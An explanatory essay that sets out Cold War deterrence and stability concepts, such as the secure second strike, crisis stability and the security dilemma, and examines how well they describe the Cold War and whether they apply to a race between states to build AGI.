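# Cold War Deterrence and Stability Concepts Applied to Artificial General Intelligence

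## What did Cold War strategists mean by deterrence and stability?

Deterrence means persuading a rival not to do something, usually attack, by shaping what it expects to happen if it does. American strategists developed most of the present vocabulary of deterrence in the late 1950s and the 1960s, when the United States and the Soviet Union both had hydrogen bombs and needed to work out what would keep either side from using them. Many of these strategists worked at or around the RAND Corporation, a California research institute with close ties to the US Air Force. Writers on artificial intelligence now apply the same vocabulary to the United States and China, because they expect that AI at least as capable as people could upset the military balance. The best-known proposal of this kind, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, takes its name from the Cold War term "mutual assured destruction". Arguments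 about AI often depend on the fairly exact meanings of the original terms.

### Deterrence by punishment and by denial

A state can deter a rival by punishment, threatening harm that would outweigh whatever the rival hoped to gain, or by denial, making the act unlikely to succeed so the rival sees little point in trying. For example, it could threaten to burn an invader's cities (punishment) or mine the mountain passes (denial). The distinction comes from the political scientist Glenn Snyder, who wanted a single framework for preventing wars and for fighting them in *Deterrence and Defense* (1961). Denial serves both purposes because the troops who would stop an invasion also discourage it.

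Punishment lacks this double use. Once deterrence has failed, carrying out the threat may gain the punisher nothing and do it great harm, so the rival has reason to doubt the threat. The rival has even more reason to doubt a threat made to protect someone else. In *Glenn Snyder's Deterrence Theory and NATO's Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War*, Yamashita lists the credibility of American punishment among the main strategic problems NATO faced in protecting Europe.

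The economist Thomas Schelling (1960) observed in *The Strategy of Conflict* that a threat must be credible to work, and that its credibility may depend on how much carrying it out would hurt the party making it. A government can commit itself to responding, for instance by stationing troops as a "trip wire" across the enemy's path or by staking its national honour on a response. Schelling argued that the threat of massive destruction may deter an enemy only if it also carries an implicit promise of nondestruction should the enemy comply, since a rival who expects ruin either way gains nothing by holding back. He also saw that a state can undermine this promise unintentionally. If it has too great a capacity to strike by surprise, its rival may attack first to avoid losing its own weapons. A few years later, in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, Schelling wrote that violence can coerce only if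 it is anticipated and "avoidable by accommodation".

### The secure second strike and mutual assured destruction

Much of the Western establishment in the 1950s assumed that two nuclear powers would automatically deter each other. J. Robert Oppenheimer compared them to two scorpions in a bottle. Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at RAND, thought this assumption was badly wrong. His essay *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (Wohlstetter 1958), printed in *Foreign Affairs* in January 1959, examined a journalist's claim that aggression would be folly even if the Soviet Union had ten thousand nuclear missiles and the United States had only ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers. That claim depends on the ten bombs reaching their targets. Wohlstetter estimated that any one of the bombers would have about a one in a million chance of surviving the Soviet attack, even if all ten were dispersed and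 heavily sheltered.

In his account, deterrence depends on the forces that remain after the enemy has struck. Strategists call nuclear forces that can retaliate even after a full attack a secure second strike. Such forces are built to withstand a disarming first strike, which destroys or disables a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival can use them.

Wohlstetter broke the task of retaliation into six hurdles. The force must

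- operate in peacetime at a bearable cost and without disastrous accidents,
- survive the enemy's attack,
- make and communicate the decision to retaliate,
- reach enemy territory,
- get through the enemy's active defences, and
- destroy its targets in spite of shelters and evacuation.

A force has to clear all six hurdles. If four weapons in five got past each of the last five (an illustrative figure), only about a third would do what their owner had threatened. Weapons that do well at one hurdle tend to do badly at another. The Polaris missile submarine, for example, was hard for an enemy to find, but its commanders might have trouble getting an order through to it.

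Mutual assured destruction (MAD) is the condition in which both sides have a secure second strike, meaning each can destroy the other even after being struck first. MAD depends on what the two arsenals can do, so it can exist without either government adopting it as a policy or planning an attack. A government may hate the condition, aim its missiles at military targets and spend heavily on defences, but it remains in MAD as long as it cannot take away the other side's ability to retaliate. *The Strategic Nuclear Balance During the Cold War*, a table that sorts the period by each superpower's capabilities, applies the term only where both have secure second strikes, and dates MAD from 1968. Whether the two governments then behaved as the theory implies is disputed.

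Forces without this security can do harm even when their owners have peaceful intentions. Wohlstetter wrote in *Another Look at the Importance of Overseas Bases*, published in Air & Space Forces Magazine, that a force able to blunt a badly planned attack might suggest an intention to strike first, unless its owner could also retaliate after a well-planned attack.

### Crisis stability

Crisis stability means that neither side gains by striking first in a crisis. The classic treatment began as a RAND paper, *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (Schelling, 1958), which asked whether two rational players could be harmed by the logic of their expectations about each other. The version in Schelling's 1960 book opens with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and finds an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly. But the burglar may think the householder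 is about to shoot, or that the householder expects the burglar to shoot, and so on. Each therefore has a motive to shoot in self-defence, and each one's motive strengthens the other's.

Daniel Ellsberg, then an economist at RAND, found a simple way to ask how much fear it takes to deter a strike. *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (Ellsberg, 1960) compares what a state can expect from striking with what it can expect from waiting. The numbers below are invented for illustration and represent losses, so smaller is better.

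| | Rival waits | Rival strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 100 |
| Strike first | 30 | 30 |

Striking first costs 30 whatever the rival had in mind. Waiting costs nothing if the rival also waits and 100 if it does not, so with a probability *q* of attack the expected cost of waiting is 100*q*. The state does better to strike once 100*q* exceeds 30, that is, once it puts the chance of attack above 30%. Ellsberg called this threshold the "critical risk". In general it is

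(cost of striking first − cost of peace) ÷ (cost of being struck first − cost of peace).

Now suppose both sides have secure forces. Striking first gains little because the rival can retaliate with its surviving weapons, so the loss from striking first rises to 95. This raises the threshold to 95%, which means a state would have to be nearly certain of an attack before striking first made sense. A false alarm or a rumour would not make it that certain. This is why strategists came to almost welcome an opponent's submarines and hardened missile silos.

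The same arithmetic shows how a weapon bought for deterrence can weaken it. Ellsberg's example was the American plan to put intermediate-range missiles in Europe, on fixed, unprotected sites where they were slow to fire. A well-planned Soviet attack could destroy them on the ground, so they would add almost nothing to Soviet losses after a Soviet first strike, but a great deal to the damage from an American one. In the table, Soviet losses from being struck first might rise from 100 to 150 while losses from striking first stay at 30, which lowers the threshold for a Soviet first strike to 20%. Soviet planners would also have noticed that the missiles were useful mainly to a side that fired first, and would have raised their estimate of the chance of an American attack. Ellsberg wrote that the method was at most "a machine for asking useful questions".

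Schelling's own result was less obvious than the burglar story suggests, because mutual fear leads to war only above a threshold. He assumed that each side had a fixed chance of attacking through error or irrationality, and that both sides knew these chances. In his main example, peace is worth 1 to each player, a successful surprise attack 0.5, being its victim −0.5, and a simultaneous attack 0. If each side has a 20% chance of attacking in this way, both see that holding back is still best for both. If one side's chance rises to 80%, the steadier side must attack in self-defence, and the other, knowing this, attacks too. With these payoffs the threshold is 50%, so war is certain if either side's chance is higher, and the "he thinks we think" spiral has no effect if both are lower.

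A true spiral needs a further mechanism, and Schelling found one in warning systems. A warning system can miss a real bomber or mistake a seagull for one, and on a fixed budget, guarding against one error makes the other more likely. A state that grows more afraid will sensibly demand less evidence before it fires, which makes an accidental launch more likely. Its rival sees this, grows more afraid, and demands less evidence too. Depending on the numbers, the process may level off or keep escalating. Both governments can be acting rationally at every step. A state may therefore gain by reducing its own ability to launch a surprise attack, or by paying to improve its enemy's alert system. Schelling compared this to two wary business partners who each keep a padlock on their joint vault. If one of them cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy one for him.

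### Preemptive and preventive attack

All of this concerns preemptive attack, in which a state strikes because its rival seems about to strike. In a preventive attack, the state strikes because it expects the rival to be stronger later, even if the rival does not currently intend to attack.

Ellsberg's threshold also covers this case if peace itself can bring a loss. Suppose the state expects that waiting, even with no attack, will leave it at the mercy of a stronger rival, and puts that loss at 20. With vulnerable forces, the threshold falls from 30% to 12.5%. If the loss from waiting exceeds 30, the state does better to strike even when it is certain that no attack is coming. With secure forces, where striking first brings a loss of 95, the threshold falls only from 95% to about 94%. Wohlstetter had made the related point that deterrence is a matter of comparative risks. He wrote that Soviet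 leaders facing defeat in a peripheral war or a spreading revolt among their satellites might judge a surprise attack the smaller risk.

Writers on AI do not always distinguish preemption from prevention. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman 2024), a critique of the case for a national race to build the most advanced AI, describes a "preemptive" attack on data centres and chip factories to stop such a project before it is finished. In the older usage, that attack is preventive. The difference matters because the usual remedies for preemption, such as better warning and more time to decide, do little to reassure a state that fears its rival's position in five years.

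### Arms races and the security dilemma

Arms-race stability means that neither side has a strong reason to build up its forces quickly. It depends a good deal on how much each side must spend to undo the other's efforts. Wohlstetter estimated that a squadron of heavy bombers with its tankers cost perhaps half a billion dollars over five years, while a Soviet missile that could destroy it on an unprotected base cost about sixteen million. Even allowing for missiles that failed or missed, the attacker had a cost advantage of ten to one or better. On those terms, a defender cannot make itself safe simply by adding bombers, and the attacker has a constant incentive to buy more missiles.

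Fear can drive an arms build-up even when neither side intends to attack the other. The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the standard account in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), which defines the dilemma as follows: many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. A householder can put bars on the windows without threatening the neighbours. Britain, however, needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and any such navy also threatened other states' coasts and trade. British ministers were quick to see the German fleet as a weapon aimed at Britain, but slower to recognise that their own fleet put German colonies and trade at risk.

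Jervis used two games to show how states can end up worse off than they need to be. In the stag hunt, a group of hunters will all eat well if everyone helps to trap the stag, but if one leaves to catch a rabbit, the rest get nothing. Every hunter prefers the stag, so only distrust prevents cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma, the temptation to defect is stronger because each player does best by defecting while the other cooperates, and in a single round defecting is the only rational choice. Governments can convince themselves they are in a prisoner's dilemma without checking whether they are in a stag hunt. Jervis cites a 1903 British army memorandum about building a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The memorandum considered what would happen if only Britain built one, if only Russia did, and if both did, and recommended building without mentioning the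 possibility that neither would.

Jervis argues that the severity of the security dilemma depends mostly on what a state would lose if it cooperated and its rival did not. A state that could survive a surprise attack, or a rival's cheating on a treaty, can wait to see what the rival does and need not match every rumoured weapon. The American debate over whether to rush the hydrogen bomb was essentially about how much the country could safely risk. Opponents of a crash programme thought the United States had enough of a margin to survive a Soviet lead, while supporters thought a Soviet lead meant near-certain catastrophe.

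Measures that calm a crisis often calm an arms race too, since survivable forces serve both ends, but the two aims can conflict. In the final chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling pointed out that concern about surprise attack may be a reason for a treaty to allow more missiles rather than fewer. Suppose a state needs about 100 surviving missiles to retaliate, and each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying its target. If the state owns 200 missiles, an attacker needs about 200 to leave it with 100. If the state owns 400, the attacker needs about 800, and if it owns 800, about 2,400. If both sides have the same limit, either may therefore be able to carry out a disarming strike when the limit is low, but not when it is high.

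### Strategic stability in practice

Strategic stability, in the narrow sense, consists of crisis stability and arms-race stability. Governments use the term more loosely. James Acton, writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2013), noted that the main text of the 2010 US nuclear policy review used "stable", "stability" and "instability" 49 times without defining them. In its broadest sense, strategic stability means little more than that states get along.

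The nearest thing to an agreed definition of stability is a joint statement on future arms talks that the United States and the Soviet Union issued on 1 June 1990. The two governments said they would seek agreements that made nuclear forces more survivable, removed incentives for a nuclear first strike, and struck "an appropriate relationship" between offence and defence (George H.W. Bush Presidential Library, 1990). They also agreed to reduce the concentration of warheads on missiles and bombers. A missile with ten warheads is a tempting target because one or two incoming warheads can destroy all ten, which gives its owner a reason to fire it early in a crisis.

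The clause about defences reflects MAD's requirement that each side be able to retaliate after a first strike. A missile shield too weak to stop a full attack might still stop the few weapons that survive a first strike, so a rival may see it as part of a plan to strike first. To improve predictability, the two sides promised to exchange information every year on planned changes in their forces. They also wanted to lower the risk of war through accident, miscalculation, terrorism or an "unexpected technological breakthrough".

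Katzke and Futerman call this the only formal agreement on strategic stability to date. China was not a party to it. They report that Chinese strategists speak of "asymmetric strategic stability", which rests on mutual vulnerability between forces of unequal size. On this view, a state with a much smaller arsenal can have a stable relationship with a larger power if enough of its weapons would survive an attack to make that power unwilling to try one. Like the American concept, the Chinese one relies on a secure second strike, and it does not require numerical parity. It also makes the smaller power sensitive to anything that might help the larger one find its missiles or shoot them down.

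A stable nuclear balance may not prevent smaller conflicts. Snyder explained why in 1965, and strategists call the problem the stability-instability paradox. *Revisiting Strategic Stability*, published by Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies (NIDS), explains that nuclear stability based on mutual vulnerability destabilises lower levels of conflict between the same rivals. If both are confident that neither will start a nuclear war, a border clash or a proxy war looks safer to begin. Schelling gives reasons to doubt that they could ever be fully confident. Governments in a crisis act on poor information and make decisions they did not plan, so any limited war could escalate into a general one, and he thought this risk contributed to deterrence. The strength of the paradox in a given case depends on how large both sides believe that risk to be.

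### AGI and superintelligence

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches or exceeds people across most important intellectual tasks, though definitions vary. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) let each contributor choose a definition and reports that most described a system able to do a general range of valuable tasks at or above human level, with a degree of autonomy. Superintelligence is AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Some writers, such as Iskander Rehman in an essay for West Point's Modern War Institute, reserve the word for AI that surpasses humans in every cognitive field.

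The choice between the terms "AGI" and "superintelligence" affects the strategic argument. A state with AGI might gain its advantage by spreading the technology through its economy, which takes time and gives rivals a chance to keep up. Katzke and Futerman therefore focus on superintelligence, which they regard as the clearest case for a decisive military advantage. For that advantage, they argue, the leap in military capability would have to be extremely rapid and undermine a nuclear power's ability to threaten retaliation.

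## Why are these ideas applied to AGI, and how well did they describe the Cold War?

Much of the nuclear language in American AI policy comes from the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. The first key recommendation in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (November 2024) was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. The Commission, which advises Congress on how trade with China affects national security, wanted multiyear government contracts for leading AI, cloud and data centre companies, and a "DX rating", the highest priority in defence procurement, for AI supplies. All twelve commissioners voted to submit the report. They defined AGI as systems at least as good as people in every cognitive domain that would also "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task".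 Most authors would call that superintelligence, so the Commission was in effect asking Congress to fund a race to something well beyond AGI in the usual sense.

Energy secretary Chris Wright took up the phrase three months later at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, which had enriched uranium for the original project. "We're at the start of a new Manhattan Project," he said in the Department of Energy's *Secretary Wright Leads AI Collaboration Event from Oak Ridge National Lab* (2025). The event was peaceful, with more than a thousand government scientists trying out AI models, but a congressman in the same release spoke of winning "the AI Arms Race". In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a programme of AI-enabled science, with an executive order (Federal Register, 2025) calling for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project".

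AI researchers and executives use nuclear comparisons too. In May 2023, hundreds of them signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. *Today's AI Threat*, from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), objects that this comparison revives the all-or-nothing thinking of the early Cold War. It suggests a better comparison is nuclear winter, whose harms are slower and less certain. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) notes that analysts have likened AI to electricity, contact with extraterrestrials and at least fifty other things. Gibbons thinks the nuclear comparison has prevailed, but that people who make it have neglected command and control.

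People often invoke the Manhattan Project and deterrence theory together, but the two lead to different policies. The project is a model for getting a weapon first, and it gave the United States a four-year lead. Deterrence theory, most of which came a decade or more later, deals with a world in which the rival has the weapon too. An official guided by the project will want to go faster, while one guided by deterrence theory will ask whether either side could disarm the other.

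### What researchers take from the nuclear age

Scholars have borrowed more widely than officials. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history or theory in order to recommend something about AI, and sorted them by the problem they address:

- Early development and governance. These works study the years between the discovery of fission in 1938 and the first bomb test in 1945, and the attempts at international control that followed.
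- International security and strategy. These works use concepts such as deterrence, arms races and the security dilemma. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction belongs here.
- International institutions and agreements. Many of these works ask whether AI needs a counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities.
- Domestic safety regulation. These works look mainly to nuclear power and aviation, for instance to rules under which an operator must show in advance that its risks fall below a set threshold.

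Hatz's central finding is that the comparison can be useful even where the two technologies differ considerably. It gives people a precise vocabulary for strategic problems, and it makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss, since governments once seriously considered handing all dangerous nuclear activities to an international body. It can also provide warnings. The Soviet Union rejected that scheme, the Baruch Plan of 1946, and one reviewed work concludes that Soviet leaders saw it as a way to lock in American dominance. Another notes that Soviet spies infiltrated the Manhattan Project, and infers that AI developers should not put off safety research in the hope that secrecy will preserve their lead. Many writers who examine an "IAEA for AI" conclude that a direct copy would fail, partly because software is much harder to monitor than uranium, and Hatz reasonably counts that conclusion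 as a lesson learned.

However, the review's design favours this conclusion. Hatz left out works that make no recommendations for AI, so a scholar who studied the comparison and concluded that it held no lessons for AI would probably not be among the 43. The review shows that people can draw lessons from nuclear history, but it was not designed to show how often those lessons are right.

In his Modern War Institute essay, Iskander Rehman defends borrowing from nuclear deterrence theory on the grounds that no other body of thought in strategic studies is as rich on mutual vulnerability, managing escalation and technological disruption. This seems right, and some of the theory applies beyond nuclear weapons. Ellsberg's comparison of striking with waiting, for example, applies to any two rivals who might each gain by moving first, provided someone can put rough values on the outcomes. Rehman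 adds that policymakers need to read the Cold War literature with discernment.

*Strange stability* (Wilson, 2025), a history of the scientists who shaped American arms control, traces some of the nuclear strategists' own vocabulary to other fields. An English criminologist coined the noun "deterrence" in the 1850s, and lawyers brought it into nuclear policy a century later. In 1954 the political scientist William Kaufmann used the criminologists' rule that the punishment should fit the crime to criticise the American policy of massive retaliation. He argued that a threat to answer a local attack with hydrogen bombs was not credible once the Soviet Union could reply in kind. According to Wilson, the comparison with crime also encouraged many Americans to see their own country as policeman and judge, and to ask whether Soviet leaders were born criminals.

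### The years before mutual assured destruction

Some writers think AI today most resembles the early Cold War, before both superpowers had secure nuclear forces. Simplified histories omit this period and describe only how both sides acquired secure forces, understood that neither could win, and kept the peace. The historian Niall Ferguson compares the present American lead in AI with the years from August 1945 to August 1949, when only the United States had atomic bombs. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, Ferguson (2026) calls American self-restraint in those years striking and sees much less sign of it in Washington now.

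Influential Americans argued against the assumptions behind this restraint. Many doubted that anyone could deter an atomic-armed Soviet Union. William Borden, then a law student at Yale, wrote in 1946 that fear of revenge did not stop pickpockets and murderers, let alone a dictator. In 1950 the State Department's Paul Nitze judged that American bombs were probably enough to deter a Soviet attack for the moment, but he warned that Soviet leaders might be tempted to launch a surprise attack once they had enough weapons to cancel the American advantage.

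If a rival cannot be deterred and is growing stronger, preventive war starts to look prudent, and some officials said so in public. In August 1950 the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, suggested in a speech that the United States should be willing to start a war to compel cooperation for peace. The Truman administration disowned the speech. About a week later the Air Force suspended the head of its war college, Orvil Anderson, who had told a reporter that he could break up the Soviet atomic sites in a week. In 1953 President Eisenhower wondered in a memorandum whether duty to future generations might require starting a war at the most favourable moment. His administration's policy papers had ruled out preventive war by early 1955.

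It is hard to say how much of this restraint came from principle. The United States had only about fifty atomic bombs in mid-1948, and the Soviet army could probably have overrun much of western Europe in response to an attack. American leaders never had to decide what to do with a lead that would have let them disarm the Soviet Union with few losses, so the monopoly is weak evidence about how a state would behave with a decisive advantage in AI. The monopoly ended when the Soviet Union tested its own bomb. American and British aircraft collected radioactive traces of the test, but Rehman reports that some senior American officials would not believe it had happened until they saw further intelligence.

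The table dates mutual assured destruction from 1968, so for the previous nineteen years both countries had nuclear weapons but did not both have a secure second strike. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 happened during this period. Kennedy and Khrushchev both wanted to avoid war but had trouble controlling events. On 27 October Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American reconnaissance plane without authority from Moscow. The same day, another American plane strayed into Soviet airspace, and American destroyers dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine, the B-59, to the surface. The destroyers' crews did not know that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts the captain wanted to prepare the torpedo for firing and a senior officer on board, Vasili Arkhipov, talked him out of it, though survivors' recollections differ. American officers planning an invasion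 of Cuba also did not know that there were tactical nuclear warheads on the island.

Schelling's theory allows for some of this, since he thought that crises deter partly because no one fully controls them. David Holloway uses the same idea in *Nuclear Weapons: An International History*, where he describes the danger that "war will occur independently of the wishes of either side". The theory explains why leaders should fear losing control, but that is not evidence that they will keep it.

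### Close calls and war plans under mutual assured destruction

False alarms continued after both sides had secure forces. In November 1979, screens at the American air defence headquarters showed a huge Soviet missile attack because data from a training exercise had got into the live system. A faulty computer chip caused more false missile warnings the following June. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported the launch of five American missiles, apparently after picking up sunlight reflected from clouds. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles.

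These episodes can count in favour of the theory. A government whose submarines will survive an attack can wait while someone checks the radar, so its threshold for striking can be high. In 1979 American officers checked their other sensors, found nothing, and stood down within minutes. But that advantage shrinks if a government plans to fire before the enemy's warheads arrive, and Soviet officials seriously considered relying on such a plan. Shaw (2026), in *Nuclear Weapons*, a review of Holloway's book, describes their "quarrel of the century" over whether to harden missile silos so that retaliation was certain, or to leave them vulnerable on the assumption that the missiles would already have been launched. A state that takes the second course makes its retaliation depend on its warning system, which brings back the pressure to act quickly that secure forces should have removed.

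Both sides also kept looking for ways to disarm each other. The Soviet Union built heavy missiles with many warheads, which threatened American silos. The United States built the ten-warhead MX missile and then the Trident II, a submarine missile accurate enough to destroy hardened targets. Its navy also practised hunting Soviet missile submarines. In 1983 President Reagan announced a programme to develop a missile shield. The world's stock of nuclear warheads grew until the mid-1980s, when it passed 60,000.

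This is consistent with mutual assured destruction having existed, since it is a condition of the two arsenals and not a policy. But it is evidence against the expectation that secure forces would leave both sides with little reason to keep building. Holloway's explanation, as Shaw reports it, is partly that officials ordered to prepare for nuclear war kept insisting that victory was possible, because they could not otherwise do their jobs. The American defence secretary Robert McNamara proposed "assured destruction" as a standard for how much force was enough, but it never became doctrine or shaped the forces. Mikhail Gorbachev later recalled that when a member of the Soviet leadership questioned a defence plant's work, the defence minister would pounce on the "immature faultfinder".

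Defenders of the simpler account can reply that war plans matter less than the people with authority to carry them out. Holloway himself finds that the leaders of the nuclear powers came to agree that nuclear war was unacceptable in some important if ill-defined way, and their conduct fits this. In 1962 Kennedy had far more nuclear weapons than Khrushchev but still chose a blockade and a secret bargain over American missiles in Turkey. In 1985 Reagan and Gorbachev jointly declared that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought, although their armed forces continued to prepare for one.

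This is a good reply, but it supports a looser claim than the theory makes. The prospect of losing even a few cities was enough to deter Kennedy, and calculations of how many Soviet weapons would survive an American strike did not reassure him. If dread accounted for much of the deterrence, then stability depended less on the exact balance of forces than strategists supposed, and more on leaders sharing a vivid idea of what war would mean, which Hiroshima had given them. People who apply the theory to AI have to ask what would produce the same dread of an AI system, since no government has yet seen one misused on that scale.

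### The uses of "stability"

Wilson disputes the usual history, arguing that the idea of stability helped keep the arms build-up going. In the Harvard Gazette's *Cold War arms-control pioneers perhaps weren’t peacemakers we thought they were* (2025), an interview about the book, he says that American strategists argued for protected retaliatory weapons before they had a theory of strategic stability, and that they then applied the theory flexibly and sometimes inconsistently, often to justify policies they preferred for other reasons. Many were advisers with ties to weapons contractors and military research bodies, and according to Wilson they always recommended more research into better weapons. Publishers Weekly's *Strange Stability*, a review of the book, says that the scientists who advised the government and warned the public also developed the weapons.

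In Wilson's account, the main harm was to disarmament. Arms controllers argued that nobody could verify disarmament, and that it would be destabilising because the first state to rearm would gain a large advantage. Wilson observes that this argument was very convenient for the institutions they represented.

An argument can be correct even if it suits the people who paid for it. Rearming first after disarmament does give a country an advantage, and missile submarines are hard to find regardless of who funded the study that recommended them. Schelling's calculation that a treaty allowing more missiles may be safer than one allowing fewer is correct on its assumptions, even though missile manufacturers would welcome it. Stability arguments also helped to restrain at least one weapon. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited missile defences because they threatened the other side's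 ability to retaliate, though it let governments continue laboratory research, which is roughly what Wilson would predict.

Wilson's more damaging claim is that advisers could describe almost any weapon they preferred as stabilising. If so, the word was little help to governments in deciding which weapons to build, and a long record of expert agreement about stability is weaker evidence than it looks. Wilson has a hunch that Silicon Valley now supplies some of the most influential advisers of this kind. One possible example is a statement from May 2026, quoted by Ferguson, in which Anthropic urges American policymakers to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months over China in frontier AI. That advice may be sound, but Anthropic would benefit if governments followed it.

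### Two mistakes, and the evidence of survival

People who apply Cold War ideas to AI can therefore make two different mistakes. The first is to borrow a sound idea whose conditions do not hold for AI. For example, secure retaliatory forces calm a crisis because enough weapons survive an attack, so the idea is of little use to rivals in AI unless they have something that would survive in the same way. The second is to borrow an idealised account of the Cold War. A planner who thinks that mutual vulnerability made the superpowers safe will expect it to do the same for rivals in AI. That would be a mistake even if AI resembled nuclear weapons in every relevant respect, because mutual vulnerability was part of a system that produced the Cuban missile crisis and the alarm of 1983.

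Most of the objections that Hatz collects from critics concern differences between the technologies: AI has uses throughout the economy, software is hard to detect, and private companies do most of the research. Someone could answer all of these objections and still be wrong about how the Cold War worked.

The idealised account persists largely because there was no nuclear war. It is natural to infer that the system was safe, but a single survival says surprisingly little about how dangerous the period was. Suppose the chance of nuclear war was either 0.1% a year or 2% a year, and that the two seemed equally likely beforehand. Over forty years, the safer world avoids war with a probability of about 96% (0.999 multiplied by itself forty times). The more dangerous world avoids it with a probability of about 45%. Seeing no war therefore raises the probability of the safer world only from 50%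 to

0.96 ÷ (0.96 + 0.45) ≈ 68%.

That leaves about a one-in-three chance that the annual risk was high enough to make war between the superpowers more likely than not within forty years. Their survival is strong evidence against much higher risks, because at 10% a year, the chance of forty years without a war would have been about 1.5%.

The evidence is even weaker if a war would have left nobody to study the question, because any historians would be looking back on a period that people had survived, no matter how dangerous it was. This applies only partly, because many people would have survived a nuclear war in 1962.

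Near misses also provide evidence, but they are hard to interpret because something prevented nuclear use in every one. The American false alarm of 1979 is fairly reassuring, because officers followed a procedure and had independent sensors to consult. The B-59 incident is not, if the accounts are right, because the outcome depended on who happened to be aboard. The Soviet Union and China fought on their border in 1969, and India and Pakistan fought in Kashmir in 1999, without using nuclear weapons. These conflicts offer some reassurance that nuclear rivals can avoid nuclear war, but less that they can avoid war altogether.

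Even if the risk was low, we cannot tell from the outcome what kept it low. One work Hatz reviews notes that history offers no direct counterfactuals, and another notes that nuclear history is a sample of one with a possibly biased record. The peace may have held because of secure forces, fresh memories of the Second World War, or the lack of a territorial dispute between the superpowers worth a major war. It also held for the nineteen years before both sides had secure forces, which gives some reason to doubt that those forces were the whole explanation.

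## Could the first state with AGI overcome a rival's nuclear deterrent?

Much of the alarm about a race to AGI comes from the idea that the winner would gain a decisive advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on every other state, including nuclear powers. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) lists this among the four main assumptions behind the case for racing. A state with AGI might well outgrow its rivals and beat them in a conventional war. To dominate Russia, China or the United States, it would also have to prevent nuclear retaliation, which is much harder.

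*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), which proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, describes two levels of advantage over rivals. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a state subdue its adversaries while their nuclear deterrents still worked, perhaps with a cyberweapon that wrecked a country's infrastructure. A "strategic monopoly" would also upend the nuclear balance, and only this amounts to a decisive advantage. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think superintelligence could provide such a monopoly by speeding up all later military innovation, and compare the only state with superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs.

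Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* that deterrence matters more to the race than AGI itself. They argue that the winner will not rule the world if AGI leaves deterrence intact. If AGI threatens deterrence, they expect states to take great risks to keep their ability to retaliate, which would endanger everyone no matter who wins.

### Routes to disarming a nuclear power

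In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment described three ways to overcome a rival's nuclear deterrent. An attacker could destroy the rival's whole arsenal in a disarming first strike, disable the networks that carry the order to retaliate, or build missile defences that stop whatever the rival launches. It could also combine these methods, for instance by using a cyberattack to delay retaliation while it hunted for launchers.

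Missile silos are hard to destroy but easy to find, so the first route depends mostly on finding submarines and mobile launchers. Seawater blocks radar almost completely, so navies listen for submarines, but modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide underwater. AI might locate them by combining faint signals from sonar, from the slight disturbance a steel hull makes in the local magnetic field, and from satellite radar that detects wakes on the surface. Underwater drones could then follow any submarines it found. Hendrycks and colleagues call the result a "transparent ocean".

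Russia and China also keep missiles on trucks that move between hiding places. Satellites and intercepted signals probably already provide more data than American analysts can read, and AI could search it far faster. Most published models of an attack on these missiles assume that the attacker bombards the whole area where a launcher might be, so narrowing that area would reduce the number of warheads needed, even if each truck's exact position remained unknown. Goldstein and Salib report that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects superintelligent AI to find an adversary's nuclear weapons with sensors and disable them with billions of tiny drones.

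The American command network has more than 150 component systems, including warning satellites, radars and communication links, and AI-assisted hackers might blind some of them or block a launch order. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that autonomous weapons could knock out command posts very quickly. But losing command might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister that may contain orders to fire if an attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union had a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, designed to retaliate automatically if an attack killed the country's leaders.

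### Fearon's case that deterrence would survive

The political scientist James Fearon makes the fullest argument against a decisive advantage, in a chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues. He starts from Schelling's observation that nuclear weapons let a state destroy its enemy's cities without first defeating the enemy's army. The size of a country's economy used to matter for its survival because it determined how large an army the country could field. North Korea has about 2% of China's population and 7% of America's, and its economy is tiny, but its nuclear weapons make an invasion far too dangerous. The United States, despite its wealth, has not persuaded North Korea to give them up either. On this view, an economic boom driven by AGI would not let a state conquer a nuclear power.

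Fearon compares conventional war to wrestling, in which strength and skill decide the outcome, and a nuclear crisis to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. A weaker state can outbid a stronger one if it cares more about the stakes. As a result, war over places such as Taiwan remains possible, but overthrowing a nuclear-armed government by force is very hard.

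North Korea is good but inconclusive evidence about wealth, because the United States also did not invade it between the 1953 armistice and its first nuclear test in 2006. Fearon also notes that Seoul is dangerously exposed to a conventional missile barrage. The example does not show what would happen if a rival could find all of North Korea's weapons, so the rest of his argument is about whether AGI could make that possible.

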